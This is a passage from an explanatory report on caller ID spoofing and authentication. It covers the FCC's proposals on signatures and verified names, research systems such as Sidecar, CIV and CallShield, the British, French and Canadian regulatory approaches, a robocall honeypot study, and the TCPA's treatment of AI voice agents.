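Carriers could fix missing signatures by replacing older circuits, but smaller carriers often lack the money and staff. In April 2025, the FCC (2025) proposed requiring providers to adopt a method of authenticating caller ID on networks that don't use internet technology. The proposal was still pending in May 2026. ATIS has warned the FCC not to base a mandate mainly on a technical standard without separate legal and factual analysis.

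Adei and colleagues describe one method, which has been a standard since July 2021. Before a provider moves the clinic's call onto an older circuit, it uploads the PASSporT to a database run by another company, filed under the calling and called numbers. That database copies the PASSporT to all the others in the country. When the call returns to an internet link, the next provider uses the two numbers to fetch the PASSporT and puts it back in the call.

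This works without changing the old circuits, but it is bad for privacy. The databases hold the tokens unencrypted, so every operator can see who is calling whom across the country, including who gets calls from which clinic. The operators are supposed to delete each record after 15 seconds, but nothing forces them to. Any provider with a valid certificate can also request tokens for calls it isn't carrying.

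Adei and colleagues designed a replacement, Sidecar, that encrypts the token with a key that only companies handling the call should be able to work out. These companies all know the calling number, the called number and the approximate time. Those facts alone would make a poor key because outsiders could guess them, so servers called evaluators add a secret:

1. The provider turns the three facts into a mathematical value, *h*. It raises *h* to a random power *r* and sends the result to an evaluator, which cannot work out *h* from it.
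2. The evaluator raises what it received to its own secret power *k* and returns the answer, *h*^(*rk*).
3. The provider removes *r*, which leaves *h*^*k*. A provider on the other side of the old circuit starts from the same facts, uses a different random power and arrives at the same *h*^*k*.

In the tested version, the provider does this with three evaluators and combines their answers into one key. It encrypts the token and stores copies on three servers, which it picks using the key, so an outsider doesn't know where to look. The evaluators regularly replace their secrets, and after each replacement nobody can rebuild the key to an older record, as long as at least one evaluator erased its old secret.

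The researchers ran a prototype of Sidecar on ten small cloud servers in several parts of the United States and simulated about 1,000 calls. It added a median of about 0.4 seconds to call setup, and less than a second for most calls. This delay is fairly harmless for a voice agent because it comes before anyone answers and does not slow the conversation. In a separate stress test with 2,000 simulated providers and a three-second limit, 54% of Sidecar's requests succeeded, against 4% for the researchers' own version of the existing standard. Both rates would be far too low for a real network, but the servers were deliberately cheap, and the comparison suggests that Sidecar handles heavy traffic better.

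The estimate of 99.9999% availability looks too generous. It assumes that each server works 99% of the time and that the service fails only when all three are down at once. That is reasonable for the storage servers, which hold identical copies. But the key depends on a response from every evaluator chosen for the call, and by the same arithmetic, all three evaluators would be working at once only about 97% of the time. The system would need some way to replace an evaluator that doesn't respond.

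No carrier has tested Sidecar on live traffic. Even if it worked perfectly, providers on both sides of the old circuit would have to use it, and it would still pass along any A attestation that was wrong.

### Ending exemptions and closing routes

In May 2026, the FCC proposed legal measures to address missing signatures. The TRACED Act, the 2019 law that mandated STIR/SHAKEN, lets the agency give providers more time in cases of undue hardship. By December 2025, only two such extensions remained, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025). One is for providers that cannot get the token required for a certificate, and the other is for small satellite providers.

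The FCC proposes to end the extension for providers without a token. Its staff found 338 filings that claimed this extension, about 3.2% of the database. In 272 of them, the provider said it did not control the network equipment needed for signing, which is grounds for a separate exemption. Another 57 gave reasons the staff considered inadequate, and the rest came from relay services. The agency is also asking whether to end the satellite extension, which only nine providers have claimed.

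These repeals would probably not add many signatures. The FCC intends to keep the exemption for companies without their own equipment and write it into its rules, because those companies have nowhere to install the signing software. Most of the 272 could presumably claim that exemption instead. The much larger exemption, for the parts of a network that don't use internet technology, comes from the TRACED Act, and the May proposals would not change it.

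The proposals on routing could have more effect. They would bar providers from intentionally sending a call over a circuit that drops the signature when they are technically able to use one that keeps it. The FCC believes that the benefits outweigh the extra cost of an internet route, but it has asked what evidence would prove intent and whether it should remove the intent requirement. Removing it would make the rule far easier to enforce, but could also penalise small companies whose routing software picks the cheapest route.

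Intermediate and terminating providers would also have to block unsigned calls that reach them over an internet link and show a US number, except calls to emergency services and other public safety calls. Gateway providers could still accept unsigned calls from abroad, since many foreign companies cannot sign them. The blocking rule would give a lazy originating provider a strong reason to start signing. The FCC recognises the danger that a dishonest provider would switch from internet links to older circuits, where the rule does not apply.

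Every intermediate provider, not just the first on the route, would have to re-sign calls that come off an older circuit before sending them onward over the internet. This should raise the signed share considerably, but all the new signatures would be C-level. Investigators could see more clearly where calls leave the older network, but the person answering would know no more about the caller, so a future jump in the TransNexus total could mean much less than it seems to. ZipDX has suggested that providers accepting an unsigned call also record which company it came from, which would make these signatures more useful for tracing.

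The FCC wants to define a foreign provider by where it was legally formed, not by where it offers service. It believes some foreign companies have set up token facilities in the United States so that their calls escape scrutiny at the border. The new definition would cover those companies, but a company formed in the United States would count as domestic even if foreign scammers ran it. The National Consumer Law Center has warned the agency about such fronts. The FCC expects providers to expose these fronts when they vet the companies that send them calls, so the border check would depend on the same providers whose vetting the agency says is too weak.

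## How can either side learn who is really on the line?

A person receiving a call can sometimes see a business name that someone has checked. A business that answers a call can test whether the caller controls a particular phone. But the name may come from an unreliable database, someone other than its owner may be using the phone, and neither check shows whether a human or a machine is speaking.

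### How a name reaches the screen

When the dental clinic's agent calls a patient, the name on the patient's screen often comes from a database rather than the call itself. In the US, according to *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (Wang, Delavar and colleagues, 2023), the caller's telephone company registers a name, typically of up to 15 characters, in a shared Caller Name (CNAM) database. The recipient's company looks up the incoming number, pays a "dip" fee and sends the name it finds to the phone.

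Because the lookup starts from the displayed number, a scammer who spoofs the clinic's number can make the clinic's name appear too. The entries can also be wrong without spoofing. In 2023, telephone companies and trade groups told the FCC that the several databases often contradict each other and that some callers register misleading names to get more people to answer. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025), a draft of its October 2025 notice, nevertheless describes these databases as the only widespread source of callers' names.

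### Signed names and paid branding

Rich Call Data (RCD) replaces the lookup by sending the caller's name with the call. The originating provider puts the name in a PASSporT and signs it, as it already does with the number. The provider can also add a logo, a photo, an email address, a location, a job title and the reason for the call. The patient's network checks the signature and passes the details to the phone, if the phone can show them.

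The IETF published two standards for Rich Call Data (RCD) in July 2025, and only one protects the caller's details with a signature. According to the FCC, the other sends them unprotected, and the ATIS standard for RCD leaves the choice to "local policy". A patient looking at the clinic's logo would have no obvious way to tell which method the provider used.

Even a signed name is only as reliable as the check behind it, which the ATIS standard makes the originating provider's responsibility. If the voice-AI platform holds the telephone account, an A-level attestation covers only the platform, so the provider would need separate evidence that the clinic is behind the call.

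Many businesses buy call branding as a commercial service instead. Hiya, TNS, TransUnion and Twilio sell versions of it, and the wireless trade group CTIA announced one for Verizon's network in September 2025. The FCC could not determine how much these services use RCD and how much they use their own methods. A clinic buying one would therefore have to ask who vets the name and whether anything protects it in transit.

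Branding has also spread to calls that staff make from mobile phones. IT Business Net's *First Orion Launched Mobile Originated Branded Calling with T-Mobile* (2026), a press release from July, describes a service that shows the business's name, logo, reason for calling and preferred callback number on supported phones. This could suit the dentist who rings patients from a personal mobile, since patients would see the practice's name and the number to call back.

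Depending on the phone, a patient may see a green checkmark for an A-level call while the phone rings, during the call, only in the call log afterwards, or not at all. Verizon told the FCC that phone manufacturers, not telephone companies, control this. Some phones may also show a spam label unrelated to the attestation level, so a patient could see both a checkmark and a spam warning on the same call.

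### How people understand a "verified" mark

The FCC worries that people will take a checkmark as an assurance that a call is not a scam. It cites no test of how people read the mark, but the concern is plausible because "verified" sounds like a judgement of the caller, while an A attestation concerns only the provider's customer and the number. Wang and colleagues also write that users have found the different attestation levels hard to interpret.

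The surveys in the notice (Federal Register, 2025) measure whether people say they would answer. In one, 73% said they would answer a call that showed the caller's name, 76% if it also showed a logo, and 78% if it also gave the reason for the call. In another, 92% said they assume unidentified calls are fraudulent, though 56% sometimes answer them for fear of missing something important. TransUnion, which sells call branding, says customers are up to 105% more likely to answer a branded call.

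These figures explain why businesses pay for branding, but they are poor evidence that it protects people. A mark that makes people answer more calls would also help a scammer who obtained one. A better test would give people genuine and fraudulent calls, with and without the mark, and count how often they trusted a fraudulent one.

### The FCC's plan to put a name beside the checkmark

In October 2025, the FCC's three commissioners voted unanimously to propose new caller identity rules, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*. Whenever the patient's network tells the phone that a call received an A-level attestation, it would also have to send a verified name. The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Summary of Caller Identification Further Notice* says this is not a general mandate to identify callers. A network could comply by no longer telling phones that calls received an A, and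 the FCC asked whether networks would do that.

Originating providers that send a caller's name would have to take "reasonable measures" to verify it. *Beyond the Banners* (Christensen, 2026) notes that the FCC defines these providers broadly enough to include call-branding vendors and anyone else who obtains the identity information at the start of the call. A voice-AI platform that signs up clinics and collects their names could well qualify.

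The FCC left open what counts as reasonable. It asked whether providers should check an individual's government identification, how a business should prove its right to use a logo, and whether a contract in which customers promise to give accurate names might be enough. In May 2026, the FCC proposed rejecting such a general promise for phone numbers, and it is hard to see why one should be enough for names.

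The notice in the Federal Register also raises two stronger options. One would require RCD for all calls on internet-based networks. The other would allow an A grade only when the provider has verified the actual caller's identity, which would close the gap between the platform and the clinic. The FCC recognises that this could eliminate A grades in many cases, at least at first. Call-blocking software would then lose some of the information it uses now.

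Supporters, including TransNexus, argued in 2023 that a trusted name would help people spot fraudulent calls, even those with an A-level attestation. T-Mobile, the trade group USTelecom and the National Consumer Law Center replied that verifying a caller's identity does not make the call lawful. Both points are right, but a verified name would still help a patient called by a dentist they have never visited.

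Verizon and several trade groups also said that a mandate was premature and that the industry needed time to try RCD. This objection is weaker now that the IETF has finished its standards and commercial services are running. It still has some force for smaller carriers, because many of them use older circuits on which RCD does not work.

Some callers have good reasons to stay anonymous. A domestic violence shelter, for example, may put someone at risk if its name appears on a shared phone. Under the ATIS standard, the receiving network should not pass RCD to the phone when the caller has asked for privacy. The FCC asked whether its rules should include exceptions for such callers.

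Under the same notice, phones would show when a call comes from abroad. Gateway providers would mark these calls, and other providers would have to pass the mark along. This could warn people about some scams, but an honest offshore call centre would get the same label as a fraudulent one. It is also unclear how the rule would treat an agent whose software runs on a foreign server while a US provider puts its calls onto the network. A definition of "foreign-originated" would settle such cases, and the FCC asked whether it should adopt one.

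The comment period ended in February 2026, and in May the FCC still described the caller-identity plan as a proposal. It has since acted on other parts of the October notice. The draft order in the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) dealt with how people withdraw consent to robocalls and with fraud alerts from banks. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* reports that the FCC adopted those changes, effective 25 November 2026. They do not include a caller-identity rule, so that proposal still appears to be pending.

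### When the agent answers the phone

Suppose the clinic's agent answers a call that shows a patient's number, and the caller asks, "When is my appointment?" The clinic's phone system may also receive the result of the signature check, which the FCC says a network can send to a business's switchboard as well as to a handset. If the call passed with an A, the number is less likely to be false.

This still doesn't tell the agent whether the patient, a partner or a thief is holding the phone. The clinic can't insist on an A either, because most calls arrive without one, including many from honest patients. The agent can reasonably use the number to find the record the caller probably wants, but it should get better evidence of who is calling before it reads anything out.

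How much evidence of identity is enough depends on what the caller could do once accepted. Commenters told the FCC that when a bank captures a number from caller ID during a customer's call, the number very probably belongs to that customer. They wanted banks to be able to send fraud alerts to such numbers, and the inference seems sensible for that purpose, but it would be a bad basis for approving a payment. Even for alerts, an impostor who gets past the bank once might have their own number stored and then receive later warnings meant for the customer.

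A familiar voice is also weak evidence, because software can imitate it. *CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) includes synthetic speech that mimics a trusted caller among the attacks a phone authentication system must withstand. A patient can change a stolen password but not a copied voice, and the patient's voicemail greeting may give a caller a sample to copy.

A synthetic voice doesn't prove fraud, because a patient might ask their own AI assistant to ring the clinic and move an appointment. If the clinic's voice agent rejected every synthetic voice, it would turn that patient away. But it could let an impostor in if it accepted any voice that resembled the patient's.

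### Callbacks and one-time codes

The clinic's agent can hang up and ring the number in the patient's file. Spoofing changes the number displayed but not where calls to that number go, so an impostor who only spoofed the patient's number would not receive the callback. The patient can check the clinic's identity the same way. Wang and colleagues quote advice from Ofcom, the UK regulator, to hang up on a doubtful call and ring the organisation's number.

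Some attackers can intercept a callback. In a SIM swap, a fraudster gets the victim's number moved to a SIM card that the fraudster controls. Others exploit weaknesses in SS7 signalling. Wang and colleagues do not consider either attack because they assume ordinary scammers cannot carry them out. That assumption is reasonable for a call about a dental appointment, but less so for one about a bank account with a large balance. A callback also gives no protection if the agent lets the caller change the number on file first.

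A one-time code avoids the second call. The clinic texts a short code to the number on file, and the caller repeats it or types it on the keypad. Typing is probably safer with a voice agent, because the cascades in the freight test often misheard spoken amounts. A correct code shows that the caller can read messages sent to that phone or has learned the code some other way.

An impostor can get past a check that relies on a texted code by ringing the clinic and the patient at the same time, telling the patient that the clinic is calling, and asking for the code that has just arrived. Rabhi and colleagues list such codes among the things phone scammers try to obtain. The clinic can reduce the danger by stating in the text message what the code will do, such as cancel Friday's appointment, and by telling the patient to ignore it unless they rang the clinic themselves.

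The operator also has to decide where to enforce the check. If the language model can open any patient's record and has only an instruction to ask for a code first, a persuasive caller may get it to skip that step. Building the check into the tool is safer, because the function that fetches appointments then returns nothing until separate software has confirmed the code.

### Automating the callback

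Wang and colleagues turned the callback into an automatic test called Caller ID Verification (CIV). It checks whether the caller possesses the number on the screen, without relying on certificates or on a provider's word. If the clinic rang a patient who used CIV, the test would work roughly like this:

1. The patient's phone receives a call that shows the clinic's number.
2. It places a second call to that number and hides a random challenge in the caller ID of the second call.
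3. The clinic's phone system reads the challenge and sends it back over the first call as keypad tones.
4. The patient's phone checks that the tones match the challenge.

An impostor never receives the second call, so has to guess the challenge. The method itself relies on spoofing, because the second call deliberately shows a false number. It also works on older circuits, because they carry both caller ID and keypad tones. The researchers built prototypes for landline, mobile and internet phones. These needed only software changes at the user's end, except that the landline version also needed a call-screening box.

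CIV dates from 2023, and stricter rules on spoofing could make it harder to use. A network that blocks calls from invalid numbers might block the second call, depending on how the phone encodes the challenge. Also, if the clinic's agent calls over one line but shows the front desk's number, the second call would go to the front desk, where the equipment would need a record of the call the platform had just placed on the clinic's behalf.

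The researchers left callers' names out of CIV because they thought filtering or a reverse lookup of the number could handle them. That seems optimistic, given the complaints about caller-name databases.

### Hiding the proof in the sound of the call

CallShield, the system that Rabhi and colleagues designed, hides data in the speech, so it needs neither a second call nor an internet connection. The two sides must first agree on a secret key through another channel, for example when a patient registers at a clinic.

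During a call, a neural network alters the speech very slightly so that each 40-millisecond slice carries one bit, or 25 bits per second. Software at the other end recovers the bits. The two devices use this slow channel to exchange four messages. The central step is a challenge and a response. One device sends a fresh random challenge, and the caller's device combines it with the secret key *K* to calculate

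response = HMAC(*K*, challenge).

HMAC is a standard function whose output is practically impossible to predict without the key. The recipient's device does the same calculation and accepts the caller if the results match. A recording of an earlier call does not help an impostor, because each call has a new challenge.

The researchers tested the system on clean speech and on speech degraded with noise, delay, filtering and compression. On clean speech at the strongest setting, the software read 98% of individual bits correctly, but only 67% of bit sequences came through perfectly, because one wrong bit spoils the whole sequence. Error correction and up to three retransmissions raised the success rate for the full authentication to 99.2% on clean speech and to more than 95% under common distortions, and no attacker without the key passed authentication.

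The main weakness is speed. Authentication takes 63 seconds on average, which Rabhi and colleagues consider practical for live calls. That is probably too slow for the clinic's reminder, which may take less than a minute, and a frightened victim could give a scammer a card number well before the check finished. The check would suit the answering agent better, which could discuss opening hours or the reason for the call while the check ran, and open the patient's record only after it succeeded.

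Both sides also need the software and a key from an earlier contact, so CallShield cannot help with a first call from a stranger. It authenticates the device holding the key, not the person using the device. If the clinic's receptionist and its voice agent used the same key, the patient's phone would accept both in the same way.

### Can a call identify the agent itself?

A patient may want to know which business is responsible for an agent, whether that business authorised the call, and whether the voice is a machine's. Existing standards partly address the first two questions. RCD can link the clinic's name to a particular call. A delegate certificate, where a provider accepts one, can show that the clinic has the right to use the number. Neither identifies the platform's software or the instructions the clinic gave it.

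Telephone companies are also working on shared interfaces that would let businesses use network services the same way across carriers. Bulpin and Adwan (2026), in *Beyond branded calling*, argue that two such projects, CAMARA and GSMA Open Gateway, could make caller authentication easier to extend across operators and countries. They work for Vodafone and First Orion, which have a commercial interest in the idea. A common interface would help a platform that serves clinics in several countries, but a patient who knew which business was calling would still not know whether the speaker was a person or an AI.

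Neither the basic PASSporT nor the RCD details that the FCC lists include a field to indicate whether the speaker is a machine. The clinic could write "automated reminder" as its reason for calling, and some phones would show it, but that would be the clinic's own description.

A dedicated field identifying the caller as a machine would be easy to add but hard to trust, because the network cannot distinguish an agent from a person and the provider would have to repeat whatever the platform reported. Honest platforms would fill in the field, which would help, for instance, people who prefer not to talk to agents. But dishonest platforms would leave it blank, so a missing label would not show that the caller was human.

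The clinic's agent has a harder problem when a patient's AI assistant calls, because it has to verify that the patient authorised this assistant to make this change, and the calling number cannot show that. If the clinic texted the patient a code to pass to the assistant, it could not tell whether the patient had given the code to the assistant or to a swindler. The clinic could instead send the patient a message naming the assistant and the requested change, and ask them to approve both on their own phone. This would at least give the patient a chance to notice a fraudulent request.

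## How do other countries deal with false caller ID?

Canada and France require telephone companies to sign calls, as the United States does. The UK decided in 2024 not to introduce signing for now. It tells telephone companies to block calls from abroad that show a British landline number. Both approaches have trouble with mobile numbers, because a traveller's genuine call home also comes from abroad and shows a domestic number. Neither stops a scammer who has obtained a domestic number through normal channels.

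### Signing in Canada and France

The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) ordered providers in 2021 to use STIR/SHAKEN on internet-based calls. The CRTC's *Reduction of reporting requirements for STIR/SHAKEN* (2025) says providers now authenticate the "vast majority" of those calls on average. About 55% of US calls arrive signed, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the US total includes calls that lost their signatures on older circuits. Some Canadian providers are only now replacing such circuits.

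The same decision ended twice-yearly reports for providers that had already filed four. The CRTC found that the figures barely changed and took a lot of work to compile. Newer signers must still file two annual reports, which include how many calls they send and receive at each attestation level, but established companies will report only when the CRTC asks. Outsiders may therefore find it harder to learn how many Canadian calls arrive with their signatures intact.

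Canada also limited signing to providers with direct access to Canadian numbers, since only they could get certificates (CRTC, 2021). A provider that got its numbers from another company had to leave the signing to a company further along the route, which had no direct relationship with the caller. A clinic's call could get a weaker attestation even if the clinic's own provider knew it well. According to *Canadian telecommunications service providers may soon have access to STI certificates*, the body that controls access to certificates later proposed new criteria, including a provider's identity and reputation, after a petition from the company Mitel.

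France treats unsigned calls more harshly. A 2020 law requires operators to cut off calls they cannot authenticate, according to *Keeping consumers informed and better protected, efficient number management* (2025), a notice from Arcep, the French telecoms regulator. French operators wrote the technical specifications, and nearly all of them use the authentication system, which also identifies the operator that started each call.

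The results so far are discouraging. The system came into widespread use in October 2024, but Arcep's *Combatting scam calls* reports that complaints about spoofed numbers rose from 531 in 2023 to more than 19,000 in 2025. Many came from people who got angry calls from strangers after scammers had displayed their numbers. Some of the increase may be because more people had heard of the complaints website. Still, so many complaints would be unlikely if the system were cutting off every unauthenticated call.

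According to Arcep, operators had been letting through calls from abroad that showed French mobile numbers, because some came from genuine travellers. Arcep also says some equipment fails to pass on the authentication data when it reroutes a call. When this happens, it recommends that operators hide the number, keep the original signature and document the fault.

The third gap is at the start of the call, where an operator might not check which number its customer displays. Arcep's December 2025 decision requires operators to list in each customer's contract the numbers that customer may display, and to block any others by technical means. This is much more concrete than the American "verified association". If the operator obeys the rule, it should stop a customer from entering a bank's number, but it won't stop a fraudster who rents a number, because that number will be on the list. In January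 2026, Arcep opened an enquiry into every operator that assigns French numbers, to find out how spoofed calls were getting through.

### Why the UK chose blocking

The UK regulator, Ofcom, considered a system much like the French one, but its *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024) announced that it would not proceed "at this time". Foreign companies would have no duty to sign calls, so most calls from abroad would get only the equivalent of a C rating in the American system. Signing alone would not distinguish travellers with British mobile numbers from people spoofing those numbers. The system would also be complex, expensive and slow to introduce. Ireland's regulator had set STIR/SHAKEN aside in 2023 because the technology needs internet-based networks.

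Blocking calls at the border is simpler. A British call carries a Network Number, which telephone companies use to identify where it came from, and a Presentation Number, which the recipient sees. The first British company to handle a call from abroad checks these numbers. Because a landline stays in one place, the company should normally block a call from abroad that shows a British landline number. This requires no cooperation from the foreign company and works on older circuits.

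The best before-and-after figure comes from TalkTalk, which told Ofcom that calls to its contact centres fell by around 60% after it began blocking calls from abroad that showed British Network Numbers, other than mobile ones. Those were presumably calls from customers about scams, but TalkTalk did not say so in its statement, or give the number of calls or the length of the comparison. The figure is encouraging, but one company's result can't represent the whole country.

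National surveys show a smaller change. Ofcom (2025) found that 42% of phone users had received a suspicious call in the three months to February 2025. A year later the figure was 37%, according to Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026). The surveys cannot show how much of this fall was due to blocking. They count every kind of suspicious call, and stronger blocking guidance, which also covered Presentation Numbers, took effect in January 2025, during the first survey period.

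*Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026), a study of spam and fraud in international calls, cites a report that Italian operators have rejected an average of 7.5 million calls a day from abroad that were disguised as Italian since 19 November 2025. That figure counts attempts, and scammers may dial again with a different number, so the number of scam calls Italians receive may have fallen by less than 7.5 million a day.

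Border blocking doesn't cover calls that start inside the country. A caller in Manchester who finds a careless British provider can display a bank's number without going through the border check. Ofcom has separate rules for such calls, including a list of numbers that banks and public bodies never use for outgoing calls. Providers should block calls showing those numbers wherever they begin. Signing could help with the remaining numbers if providers checked their customers properly, and Ofcom's objections to signing are weaker for domestic calls than for foreign ones.

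### Travellers' mobile numbers

Suppose a British dentist on holiday abroad rings a patient in the UK. The call comes from abroad and shows a British mobile number, as a spoofed call might. Over 4G or 5G, the dentist's own network normally carries the call back to the UK and checks the number on the way. Over 2G or 3G, the call may pass through other companies that cannot check the number.

Ofcom therefore exempted mobile numbers from its blocking rules. The number of calls BT was blocking fell gradually after July 2022, and BT suspected this was partly because scammers were switching to mobile numbers. In 2026, Ofcom asked the mobile operators how many calls from abroad showed British mobile numbers. The total was around six times the number they knew to be genuine, with individual operators' estimates ranging from about four to thirteen times. The difference includes some lawful calls from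 internet services, but Ofcom thinks it likely that criminals make tens or even hundreds of millions of these spoofed calls each year.

From 15 July 2027, the first British company to receive such a call must mark the number as withheld unless the call arrives by a route that verifies it. The call still goes through. France introduced a similar rule on 1 January 2026, except in Saint Martin, where it starts in 2028. The French regulator, Arcep, says more than 80% of calls from travelling French subscribers were already authenticated by the end of 2025, so the rule should affect only a minority of those calls.

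Hiding the number removes a false reason to trust the caller, but it may not discourage people from answering as much as Ofcom hopes. In Ofcom's February 2026 survey, 24% said they were likely to answer an unfamiliar British mobile number, 17% a withheld number and 8% a foreign number with an unfamiliar country code. If people behave as they say, a scammer abroad would get more calls answered by faking a British mobile number, even if it is then hidden, than by showing a real foreign one.

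Ofcom considered stricter options, including the system used in Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia, which check with the operator that owns a number whether the phone is really abroad. Ofcom feared delays and errors, and worried about the security of any central database listing everyone who was travelling. It also rejected outright blocking, because that would cut off genuine travellers on older networks. The consumer group Which? complained that Ofcom had not estimated the cost of blocking. That is a fair criticism, although a cost estimate would not have made it possible to tell genuine callers from scammers.

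Ofcom had also proposed making operators route travellers' 2G and 3G calls through their home networks, which could have checked and restored the numbers. It dropped the idea after learning how many agreements the operators would have to renegotiate, since each has several hundred foreign partners. Some honest travellers' numbers will therefore show as withheld, and phones set to reject anonymous calls may not ring when they call.

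None of this affects scam calls from genuine British SIM cards, such as those in a SIM box. The Communications Council UK, a trade body, warned that people might trust visible mobile numbers more once the spoofed ones disappear. Ofcom accepts there is some risk of this.

### What happens to a voice agent hosted abroad

A dental clinic in London might use a voice-AI platform whose servers are in Virginia. As in the United States, how the call is treated depends on where it joins the telephone network. If the platform sends the audio over the internet to a British provider, which starts the call on its own UK network, the call should not face the checks applied to calls from abroad. If a foreign provider starts the call, the outcome depends on the number the agent displays.

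| Number shown | If nobody verifies the call | How the agent can show the number |
|---|---|---|
| British landline | The first British provider should normally block it | A provider demonstrates that a UK customer is calling |
| British mobile | It connects with the number withheld, from July 2027 | The call uses an authorised route that permits display |
| French landline | Operators must cut it off | The clinic's French operator lists the number and authenticates the call |
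| French mobile | It connects with the number hidden | The same |

The British exception for landline numbers suits voice agents because Ofcom's guidance expressly includes calls from UK customers whose traffic runs on cloud services abroad. A provider can support its case by getting assurance that the number belongs to the company that started the call, or that the customer has transferred it to that company. That works if the clinic rents a number from the platform's provider. It is harder if the agent shows the clinic's front-desk number, which another company assigned. The provider would then presumably need other evidence that the clinic has a right to the number.

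Mobile numbers are more awkward. Some internet calling services rent out virtual mobile numbers that have no SIM card or handset, and trade bodies told Ofcom that calls from these numbers could permanently show as withheld. Ofcom replied that the services can use landline numbers or authorised routes into the UK. That seems reasonable for a clinic choosing its first number, but less so for one whose patients already know its mobile number. The guidance is also a little unclear, because the cloud exception covers British numbers in general, while in a new paragraph Ofcom tells providers to withhold mobile numbers on calls from abroad. A platform would be wise to clarify this with its provider before July 2027.

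Canada's signing rules alone would not stop the call from connecting, but a gateway provider could not properly give it full (A-level) attestation.

Some countries also use the phone number itself to label the type of call. Since August 2025, Chile has required commercial callers to use the prefix 600 for calls the customer asked for and 809 for unsolicited ones, according to Altwlkany and colleagues. France is creating a category of numbers for automated calls that serve the public interest, open only to organisations that ministers have approved. A French public body's voice agent might one day use one of these numbers. These labels are easy to understand, but a scammer who can spoof an ordinary number may be able to spoof a labelled one too.

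### Are robocalls mainly an American problem?

Altwlkany and colleagues at the communications company Infobip tried to measure this with a honeypot, a set of unused phone numbers that exist only to attract unwanted calls. On a typical day, the honeypot had about 12,000 US numbers and 102,000 in other countries. It ran from June 2025 to February 2026, with a long break in the summer and a short one in November.

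For most of the analysis, the system rejected each call and recorded the time, the calling number and the number called. The researchers discarded any caller ID that appeared only once, since it might have belonged to someone who misdialled. That left 8.7 million calls to numbers in 65 countries, and 95% of those calls went to the United States. Dividing by the average stock of numbers gives 692.6 calls per US number and 4.25 per number elsewhere, a ratio of about 163 to 1.

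The ratio is probably less exact than it looks. The calls reached 240,163 different US numbers, about twenty times the average stock. Either the US numbers changed constantly or the stock figure is incomplete, and the paper doesn't explain which. Some recycled numbers may also have attracted calls meant for their previous owners. Dividing the US calls by all the US numbers that received any gives about 35 each, still eight times the figure for other countries. The finding that US numbers attract many more calls therefore seems reliable, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

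The 8.7 million calls may also not all have been robocalls, because nobody can tell from a rejected call whether a recording or a person was waiting to speak. In other periods, the honeypot answered, warned callers that it was recording and kept the audio. Only about 25% of the US recordings and 41% of the others contained any speech. Call volume sometimes fell tenfold when the honeypot began answering, perhaps because the callers' software recognised from the warning that a machine had answered.

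About 90% of the calls showed a number from the same country as the number they reached. The researchers call this strong evidence of spoofing, but a robocaller in Texas with a properly rented Texas number would produce the same record. Border blocking could stop a foreign caller with a false US number but not the Texan. If American banks are right that most illegal calls start inside the country, British-style blocking would achieve less in the US than it seems to have achieved for TalkTalk.

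The recordings suggest that scammers can also get around caller ID checks by giving a number to ring back in the message. About a third of the US calls that the researchers analysed gave such a number, compared with 1.8% of those elsewhere. The scammer needs the number to work, so it is usually real, and hiding or blocking a false caller ID doesn't affect it.

The study supports the claim that Americans get far more of these calls than the average across the other countries, but it can't show that the problem is small in every other country. The UK alone received about half of the non-US calls, but the study doesn't say how many British numbers were in the honeypot, so readers can't calculate a British rate. The study also cites an estimate from the call-protection company Hiya that Brazilians get 28 spam calls a month. A US consumer group's count works out to about 7.5 robocalls a month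 per American. The definitions differ, since spam includes calls from live salespeople, but Brazil clearly has a large problem too.

The study also does not test whether signing works. Altwlkany and colleagues write that STIR/SHAKEN has "frankly, not been effective", but all their data come from after signing began. The United States may attract more calls because its residents are wealthy, share a language and are cheap to call, regardless of what its telephone companies do about signatures.

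## Is an AI agent's voice an "artificial voice" in law?

An AI agent's voice is almost certainly an "artificial voice" in law, at least when the agent opens the call. The TCPA restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", even if the number they display is genuine. A voice agent's speech fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial", and the FCC ruled in 2024 that the restriction covers AI-generated voices. But since 2025 trial judges no longer have to accept the FCC's reading, and no court appears to have decided the question for an agent that holds a conversation. An operator has a better defence if a human starts the call and the agent joins later.

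### What the TCPA prohibits

The key words are in two paragraphs of the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, section 227(b)(1). Paragraph (A) covers cell phones, emergency lines, hospital rooms and a few other kinds of line, and (B) covers residential lines.

| Element | Paragraph (A) | Paragraph (B) |
|---|---|---|
| The call | "to make any call" | "to initiate any telephone call" |
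| The voice | "an artificial or prerecorded voice" | "an artificial or prerecorded voice" |
| The message | No such element | "to deliver a message" |

Both paragraphs allow emergency calls and calls to people who have given prior express consent. The dental clinic's patient has a mobile phone, so paragraph (A) applies to the reminder. Paragraph (B) may also apply, because a mobile phone may count as a residential line. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), a case in the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states), neither side disputed that a man's mobile phone was also his residential line.

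Paragraph (A) also bans calls from an autodialler, which the law defines as equipment that can generate numbers randomly or in sequence. The clinic's platform rings patients from a list, so it may not be an autodialler. But either an artificial or a prerecorded voice is enough to bring a call under the ban, even without an autodialler. The software creates the agent's speech during the call, so unless it plays a stored greeting, the case depends on whether the agent's voice is "artificial".

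A person who receives an illegal call can sue for $500 per violation, or for the actual loss if that is greater. The court can triple the award if the violation was wilful or knowing. A clinic that illegally called 1,000 patients once each could therefore owe $500,000, or $1.5 million if the court tripled the award.

### The FCC's 2024 ruling

Congress did not define "artificial". The FCC opened an inquiry into AI calls in November 2023 and ruled on the question in February 2024, a few weeks after the robocalls that imitated President Biden. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned briefly that AI voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them".

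Much of the ruling concerns voice cloning, which imitates a real person, but the FCC applied the same reasoning to wholly invented voices. It also refused to make an exception for technology claimed to be "the equivalent of a live agent". In its 2023 inquiry, the FCC had discussed software that deals with people as though it were a human caller, so it had considered conversational systems.

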